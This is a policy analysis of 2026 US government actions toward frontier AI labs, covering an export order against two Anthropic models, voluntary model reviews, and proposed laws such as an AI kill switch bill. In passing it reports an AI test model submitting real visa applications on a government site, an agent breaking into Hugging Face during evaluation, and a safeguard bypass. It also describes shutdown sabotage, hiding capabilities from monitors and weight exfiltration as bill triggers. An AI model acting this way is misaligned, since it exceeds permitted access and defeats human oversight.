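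On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Reuters quoted a person close to the company as saying that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with hacking.

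### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its main demand. Until further notice, Anthropic had to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The term covers nearly everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as companies incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered exports to a bank in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

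Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality as requests came in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Its older models stayed on sale.

On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff were at the Commerce Department the next day. On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration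 Regulations*, 2026). On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American firm that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down (The Next Web, 2026).

A second letter came on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Lutnick's decision that Anthropic could again give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list held more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, probably because officials could list everyone who would use Mythos 5, which nobody could do for a public service.

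On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. In return the company had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for its present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and no appeal procedure.

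### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides accept that the Amazon researchers got past a safeguard. They disagree about how much it mattered and how Anthropic reacted.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the flaw, that the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it. He said Anthropic refused because it cared more about keeping a consumer product on sale than about safety, and that the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which supports Sacks's account of the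 refusal.

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence and that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no leading company could release a new model. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same flaws in tests. Fable 5 had also written code in one case to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could do the same.

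The company ran these tests itself and had reason to want that result. But officials have published nothing to contradict them, and Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre judged both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If models that stayed on sale could do the same work, the order did very little to keep that ability from foreign spy agencies.

The best case for the government is that officials were worried about the next flaw. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills. Anthropic had said that somebody would probably find a general way around such safeguards one day. A small gap three days after release might reasonably have alarmed officials who had just learned how dangerous the underlying model could be. It is harder to see why that worry would disappear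 in eighteen days, since the underlying model had not changed. Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refused harmless requests from programmers more often.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions from a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House about the flaw, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." When the committee asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred it to the testing centre.

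Some observers suspected that the June order was revenge against Anthropic. The company and the Pentagon had been fighting since February, when Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This evidence suggests revenge, but the government dropped the order within three weeks while continuing its separate fight over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, which would be surprising if the order had been meant only to hurt the company.

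### Two legal grounds

To find out whether it needs an export licence, a company usually looks up its product on a list and checks the destination and the buyer. In an is-informed letter, the export bureau instead tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the normal use of these letters as stopping an American firm from selling chips or chip-making machines to particular customers in China. The bureau often follows such letters with a public rule.

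Imposing a licence requirement by is-informed letter takes less deliberation than granting a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process. He said this one had not, and that no such review was required.

Lutnick cited two grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second was a regulation that lets the department send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

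The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some basis in fact. But there was no precedent for using that ground, a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence officers, to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, including Canadians. The first ground has a procedural weakness, because the 2018 act also provides for consultation between agencies and notice to the public before officials identify an emerging technology. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process, and if not, why he could skip it.

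### Is a prompt an export?

The larger problem was that both grounds apply only to exports, re-exports and similar transfers, and Anthropic's customers never receive the model, only its answers.

The order relied on the deemed-export rule to cover foreign customers inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. The export bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and that even a brief look at an item may not count as a release. Users of Fable 5 see neither its weights nor its design.

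The bureau had also said three times, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use a program over the internet was not an export as long as no technology or source code changed hands. Cloud computing companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau power over remote use. The vote suggests that many members thought the bureau lacked that power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about what the law already allows.

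Officials had several replies open to them:

- Export controls have always covered intangible knowledge as well as goods, as Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, puts the government's case, and a powerful AI model is exactly the kind of civilian technology with military uses that they exist to govern.
- A foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Access might then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this.
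- The answers may be controlled technology even if the model isn't. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein raised this possibility.

The second reply conflicts with how the bureau treats ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The third reply would justify controlling particular dangerous answers, but Lutnick named the two models in his letter without specifying which answers, or which controlled items, he had in mind.

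The model weights are a much easier case because they are the technology itself, so showing them to a foreign employee is probably a release. President Biden's officials had put weights on the control list in January 2025, but Trump's officials dropped that rule in May 2025, so an ordinary list-based control was no longer available. The order had a stronger legal basis for keeping Anthropic's foreign researchers from the weights than for cutting off the customers whom officials were worried about.

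Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written after the letter became public, called it novel and uncertain, and sanctions law an even weaker alternative, partly because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects informational materials. Legion's lawyers made a similar argument about Fable 5 in their complaint. The government lifted the order a week after they filed, which probably left the judge with little to decide. Mayer Brown suggested a more regular method for the future, in which the bureau could publish a control under its temporary category for newly identified technologies, with technical thresholds that applied to every developer.

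### What the order left alone

The letter restricted who could use the models, but not Anthropic's computers, its training runs or its plans for the next model. Anthropic's American staff could still use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for research while the public could not. Foreign staff lost access for two weeks. Rozenshtein pointed out that they might include people the company needed to repair the flaw, and that a lasting rule of this kind would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad.

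The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical bottleneck, because inspectors can track crates by serial number but cannot track software. The events of June 12 partly contradict this. A model that runs only on its maker's servers has a bottleneck, and Anthropic closed it within hours, although it could not block only foreigners. The argument holds much better for a model whose weights anyone can download, as critics of the old encryption rules found when the PGP program spread abroad.

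### From voluntary review to the Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. No published order required OpenAI to wait, but the company wrote that it was limiting the release at the government's request, as a short-term step. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release twelve days later, on July 8, according to Axios.

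On August 4, officials presented the details of the voluntary review at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to the framework, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of it from reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework covers models that are closed (their weights cannot be downloaded), match the state of the art, and present national security risks, though officials had not clearly defined the last two criteria. Developers may hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release.

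During that time the model reportedly sits in a secure environment where officials log all access and the company's own employees have only limited use of it. If so, the framework goes further than the June letters in one respect, by restricting American staff as well. It seems to leave out models with downloadable weights, which include the Chinese models that worry officials most. Some people in the industry thought leaving them out would help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, while others feared that customers would prefer products that looked government-approved.

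In September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with Trump on what he calls super intelligence. No court can enforce the accord, but Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Trump had described it as "morally binding".

Early in October Trump put his scattered AI advisers into one task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first case involved Anthropic again. A model the company was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic reported the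 episode itself.

The task force told AI companies that they must disclose such incidents immediately and that it would not tolerate delay. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. According to a White House account, the members did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day three federal agencies published practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents during the training of advanced models.

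So the government was demanding reports that no law required. Trump had revoked Biden's compulsory reporting order in January 2025. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company and not a strong source, says the task force later tried to encourage reporting by urging agencies to limit penalties for companies that come forward. That would address the risk of being punished for reporting, which Thomas Butler's prosecution had raised for biologists.

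### Voluntary, or a licence by another name?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published in August by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that these steps together amounted to licensing. Officials now decided what standards a model must meet, who got it early and when the public could have it, and companies had seen in June what might happen to a firm that displeased them. Since the criteria were secret, a president could in principle favour a company in which his family had invested. The think tank accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. Its main objection was that Congress had set no limits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues from the other side, also called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

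The administration describes the system as voluntary. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under it. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, told Curi that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials favor outside audits and reports to company boards, which they think can be as powerful as government oversight because companies have duties under securities law.

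The administration's description is accurate under the wording of the law, since a company that skipped the review would break no rule. But Kessler undermined that description when a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, an author could ignore the agency's objection and publish without penalty, whereas an AI company that ignored the Commerce Department would risk having its product switched off while it fought in court.

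"Licensing" is not quite the right word either, because a licensing law normally tells applicants what they must show and lets them appeal a refusal, and companies have neither protection here. But officials are not known to have refused any American model permanently, and OpenAI's wait was short.

At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The task force has been firmer about audits, giving developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). As of December 4, Congress also had three serious bills on advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The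 MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before a company released an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

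## Which of these tools would fit an AI laboratory?

The AI bills now before Congress mostly concern the release of models, but automated AI research could begin months before a release. Officials can control a laboratory only through something it needs, so which powers would work depends largely on a few features of the leading AI companies.

### What an AI laboratory depends on

AI laboratories run on private money. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for companies that train large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company of that size could give up any federal research grant.

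AI laboratories also keep their best methods as trade secrets, so officials who waited for a patent application or a journal article would learn little. Anthropic's framework would have laboratories test how well they protect "algorithmic secrets", among other things, and would let companies black out trade secrets in their public reports.

An AI laboratory's finished product is a file, which a thief can copy without removing anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* warned in 2025 that most frontier laboratories were unprepared on security as automated AI research approached. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in April that the Chinese Communist Party seemed to treat hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology. The party also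 buys data from vendors and intercepts it in transit.

The computers are much harder to hide or move. One bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing at cloud prices, which implies thousands of chips running for weeks. Laboratories often rent those chips. As Rozenshtein notes, Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing, so officials could go to the supplier as well as the laboratory.

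Many researchers at AI laboratories are foreign. The Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again before it fully lifted the June 2026 order, probably because the company could not easily do without them.

AI companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during an internal evaluation. The agent used a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Claude writes about 80 percent of Anthropic's code (The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*).

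Finally, rivals offer models that anyone can download, and these models are close behind. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, once put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that by December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

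### One laboratory and four demands

Suppose that on a Monday in early December 2026 an American laboratory tells the Commerce Department that its AI systems now do most of its research and that progress has sped up sharply. The laboratory takes no federal grants, rents much of its computing, employs many foreign engineers, and is training its next model. No president has declared an AI emergency.

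The scenario is plausible. Anthropic warned on June 4, 2026 that AI might soon improve itself with little human help, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* put the breakthrough perhaps two years away. But officials would struggle to tell whether the laboratory was right. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure, because a company could automate all its coding and still wait weeks for each experiment.

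Suppose the government nevertheless wants full information within a week, a 30-day hold on the training run, containment of the weights and methods, and staff moved to safety work. The table shows whether each tool could meet each demand. "By consent" means the laboratory could refuse.

| Tool | Information in a week | 30-day hold | Containment | Staff on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing enemy-owned patents | No | No | No | No |
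| Patent secrecy order | Only what an application describes | No | Only methods in an application | No |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear work only | No | Nuclear data only | No |
| Pathogen registration | Listed pathogens only | No | No | No |
| Funding pause or condition | Needs federal money | Needs federal money | Needs federal money | Needs federal money |
| Research or purchase contract | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |
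| Voluntary review of papers or models | By consent | By consent | By consent, before publication or release | No |
| IEEPA | Foreign dealings only | No | Foreign dealings only | No |
| Export is-informed letter | Export records | Only by excluding foreign staff | Release to foreigners | No |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes | No | Reports on security only | No |
| Defense Production Act, rated order | No | Indirectly, by taking the computers | No | Computers, not people |
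| Defense Production Act, allocation | No | Possibly, on weak legal ground | No | Computers, not people |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |

### Information within a week

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act fits this demand well. Officials could ask for records, inspect the site and question executives under oath, regardless of who had paid for the research. They would first have to define the purpose of the inquiry, but that need not take more than a day or two. Biden's reporting programme had 90 days to begin because it covered a whole industry. The federal paperwork rules that slow such surveys apply only when an agency questions ten or more people or firms.

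A laboratory that had raised the alarm itself would probably answer. If it refused, the government would have to ask a court to enforce the demand, which would use up the week. The laboratory could also argue, as the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and other critics of Biden's order did, that the act gives no general power to regulate AI. That argument is weaker against a single urgent inquiry than against permanent reporting. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the administration to go further and require reports from laboratories under the same part of the act, but only on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological and similar weapons. A report on automated research would fall outside that limit unless officials could tie it to one of those dangers.

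The power under section 705 also expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it. After that, the Commerce Department could use the 2018 export law to subpoena records, but it would have to connect its questions to exports. California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The federal government doesn't receive those reports, and their schedule doesn't suit a crisis.

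The voluntary review of new models would help less than its name suggests, because the executive order behind it tied coverage to a test of hacking ability. The review might not cover a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking.

The government could therefore have the documents within the week, but it probably could not assess them independently that quickly. It would also need access to the model, up-to-date testing methods and people who have worked at a laboratory, and Khan notes that it currently has none of these.

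### A 30-day hold on the training run

None of the tools clearly meets this demand. Since the steel seizure case of 1952, the president can't simply order the company to stop, and the statutes that let officials halt research outright cover things like nuclear plants and drug trials.

Allocation under the Defense Production Act comes closest to fitting an AI laboratory. Officials could issue a directive within days, though an order to leave a data centre idle would stretch a law meant for getting supplies. A more interesting option is a rated order to the laboratory's cloud provider. The Air Force could order a month of computing under a DX rating, and the provider could hardly reject the order on the ground that it doesn't sell computing. It would have up to ten working days to accept, and would then have to serve the Air Force first. The training run would stop for lack of chips, and the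 laboratory could later resume it from a saved copy.

This would work only if the Air Force had a real use for a very large amount of computing. A judge would probably look unfavorably on an order meant to deprive another customer of computing. The laboratory might also move the run to another provider or to its own machines. Waiting ten working days for a reply would use up nearly half of the hold officials wanted.

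An export letter would take effect the same day but would not stop the research. It could keep foreign engineers away from the technology, which would slow a laboratory that relied on them. But in this laboratory AI systems do most of the research, and American staff could keep them running. For the same reason, automation weakens any control that works through people.

A company could also agree to stop. Anthropic wrote in its June warning that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* explains that rival companies and governments would have to take part. A section 708 agreement approved by the attorney general could protect American companies from antitrust suits if they paused together, but it could not bind a foreign laboratory. A company that paused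 alone for 30 days would lose about a third of a three-month lead over the best downloadable model, while its American competitors carried on.

Officials might still get a 30-day hold by acting on doubtful legal authority. The June order lasted 18 days, and the government withdrew it before the court ruled on the customer's lawsuit. A 30-day order could also expire before a judge decided whether it was lawful. The shorter the hold, the less its legal basis matters, which should worry anyone who thinks a president might misuse the power.

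### Containing the weights and methods

Export law provides the strongest legal basis here. The Commerce Department could send the laboratory an is-informed letter the same day, requiring a licence before it released the weights or its training methods to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. Publication of the weights would be harder to stop, because the export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. The laboratory would have to treat the letter as forbidding publication itself, and it could then raise the free-speech arguments that Daniel Bernstein made about his encryption program.

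An export rule governs what a company does with its own technology, but it does not stop spies or set security standards for the laboratory. Officials can require barriers and alarms for anthrax because Congress passed a law on pathogens, but no similar law covers model weights. They could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to ask how a laboratory protects its weights, and they might be able to use Title III to pay for better protection if the company wanted it.

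The government can classify information only if it owns or controls it, except for nuclear information, which is secret as soon as it is created. An AI laboratory could put new results under government control by signing a research contract, as contractors did in the Second World War. The two sides might sign a letter of intent within a week, but a rich company would have little reason to give up control of its main asset.

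Training methods are harder to contain than weights. A model's weights are an enormous file, so a security team can watch for large transfers. A training method that halves the cost of a model may be simple enough to explain in a conversation, and an engineer can remember it and take it to a new job. Theft of trade secrets is already a federal crime, but prosecutors act after the theft. A patent secrecy order would bind the inventors directly, but only if they applied for a patent.

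### Moving staff to safety work

No current tool lets officials reassign a company's employees. The Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment, and the military draft, which helped keep scientists on war contracts in the 1940s, ended in 1973. Officials could use a rated order to require a safety study, but they could not make unwilling researchers put serious thought into it.

If AI systems do most of the work in a laboratory, the researchers matter less than the computers, and moving effort to safety mostly means giving safety experiments more chips and more copies of the model. Officials know how to allocate chips. They could reserve part of the laboratory's computing for defence-related safety tests, and they would have a better argument for this than for keeping a data centre idle, since the machines would be used for the stated purpose. They would still depend on the company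 to run the tests honestly.

A contract fits better if the laboratory is willing. Vannevar Bush's wartime office could review a project within a week and let the work begin before anyone had signed the final terms. The government could pay for the computing, and a section 708 agreement could let competitors share what they found. A company that had just reported itself to the government might well accept a contract.

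### A power to block deployment

Six days after Anthropic's warning, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for a stronger law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. He proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

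Anthropic's framework, published alongside the essay, describes how this might work. The agency would need more than its own opinion of a model to act. It would have to find that a company had failed to publish the required reports, that the outside evaluator was unqualified, biased, or given too little time or access, or that the company's or evaluator's assessment had identified a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

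OpenAI's blueprint from the same month is milder. Khan explains that it would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the company could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore have almost no power.

Critics doubt the motives of both companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance, or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Khan argues more specifically that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan could burden a start-up just as it reaches the frontier. Anthropic's size threshold would spare small firms, but any firm that caught up would bear the full cost.

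For the laboratory in the scenario, Amodei's proposal would mainly make more information available. Companies would have to publish a risk report every six months covering any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The proposed power to block applies to deployment, so the training run could continue. Amodei accepts that the government may later need harsher measures if AI comes to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

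### The kill switch bill

The bill that deals most directly with emergencies is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to cut off users or shut a system down.

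A covered incident is one of four things, and only if it happens outside testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its makers did not intend that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from the people monitoring it;
- it escapes control, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

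The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If he did not respond within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over a month, which a very rich company might conceivably pay to finish a model it thought would put it ahead.

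In the scenario, the Secretary could do nothing under this bill because fast research is not a covered incident. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before, which leaves out a model used only in-house. Broadband Breakfast pointed out the same gap in the case that prompted the bill, since OpenAI's agent was using an unreleased model in a test. The Secretary could widen the definitions by rule and would have to update them every year, so the gap might close in time.

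The bill has one sensible feature for less dramatic cases. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider graduated responses, such as slowing a system, switching off one capability, or going back to an earlier version. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued for intermediate options like these after the June order took two models offline worldwide.

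At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats will hold the House majority and he will take their fourth-ranking post.

### Security as a government duty

Other proposals focus on containment. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to each business. The economic case for this is fairly strong. When a company decides how much to spend on guards and secure computers, it will consider its own losses from a theft, but not the harm to everyone else if a hostile government gets the model.

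The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the government would be better at security. Lohn's testimony mentions the theft of federal personnel records, and the Army's laboratories mailed out live anthrax by mistake. Security measures also tend to affect foreign staff first. If a laboratory lost many of its best engineers because of them, a rival might be able to compete without stealing its weights.

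### One national project

The boldest proposal is for the government to build the most advanced AI itself, or to merge the private laboratories into one programme. In November 2024 the US-China commission recommended that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Officials running the laboratory could meet all four demands with an internal order. To take over a laboratory, though, the government would need a new law, because Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and it would have to pay the owners.

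Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman attack the idea in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper first circulated around the end of 2024. They start from the assumptions of people who want to race:

1. Superintelligent AI would give the country that controls it a decisive military advantage.
2. Rival governments understand this.
3. A rival that expected to lose the race would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finished.
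4. The leader, fearing the rival, would have a strong reason to skimp on the work of keeping the system under control.
5. If the leader won anyway, a few people would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing defeats its own purpose and that both countries would do better to restrain themselves together. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint if it can trust the other to hold back.

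The argument depends on that belief. If China could secretly train a powerful model, an American government that held back would be taking a large risk, and supporters of a national project can argue that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The argument also depends on rivals believing that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, since a government that thinks it is mostly marketing has no reason to attack anyone over it. But the argument doesn't count against every kind of national project, because one programme under one command might be easier to inspect under a treaty than several competing companies.

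The history of the atomic bomb weighs against a national AI project. The Manhattan Project could rely on the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium, but when a national AI project began, foreign models that anyone could download would be only months behind.

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 report by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke for the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the government would gradually take more control of the laboratories through contracts, rules and pressure, because it could get most of what it wanted without the trouble of owning them. Events in 2026 have followed this pattern fairly closely. The administration imposed an export order, then a secret framework for reviewing models, then an accord with the industry, which it presented as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’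 executive order and industry accord*). That autumn Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the Super Intelligence Force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against laboratories that didn't cooperate (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

### Favourites and enemies

Any power strong enough to stop a laboratory would also let a president punish a company he disliked or protect one he favoured. People with different politics have raised this objection. The left-leaning Center for American Progress cites what it calls Trump's history of corruption and retaliation against enemies. A writer in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, complained that the June executive order moved judgements about AI from an open standards agency to the security services. Heath (2026) wrote in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the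 same order rested on broad discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking.

Supporters of new powers can reply that the danger already exists. The Brennan Center observed that Commerce used an export law with no standards for AI to act against Anthropic before the executive order's testing process could have started. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write proper standards and a defined process. Such a statute might limit a president more than the present arrangement does, but only if it replaced the older powers. None of the proposals described here would clearly stop officials from sending another export letter when the result under the new law was inconvenient.

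Amodei wanted any blocking power to include protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic's framework offers several kinds. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. It might also have to go to court before punishing anyone. In an emergency it could act first, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld it.

This last safeguard is better than the kill switch bill's, which leaves an order in force while the company appeals. It might still fail in the scenario, because the judge would have to decide within days whether a company's research had become dangerous. Most of the evidence would come from the company, and there would be no agreed measure of how fast AI was improving AI.
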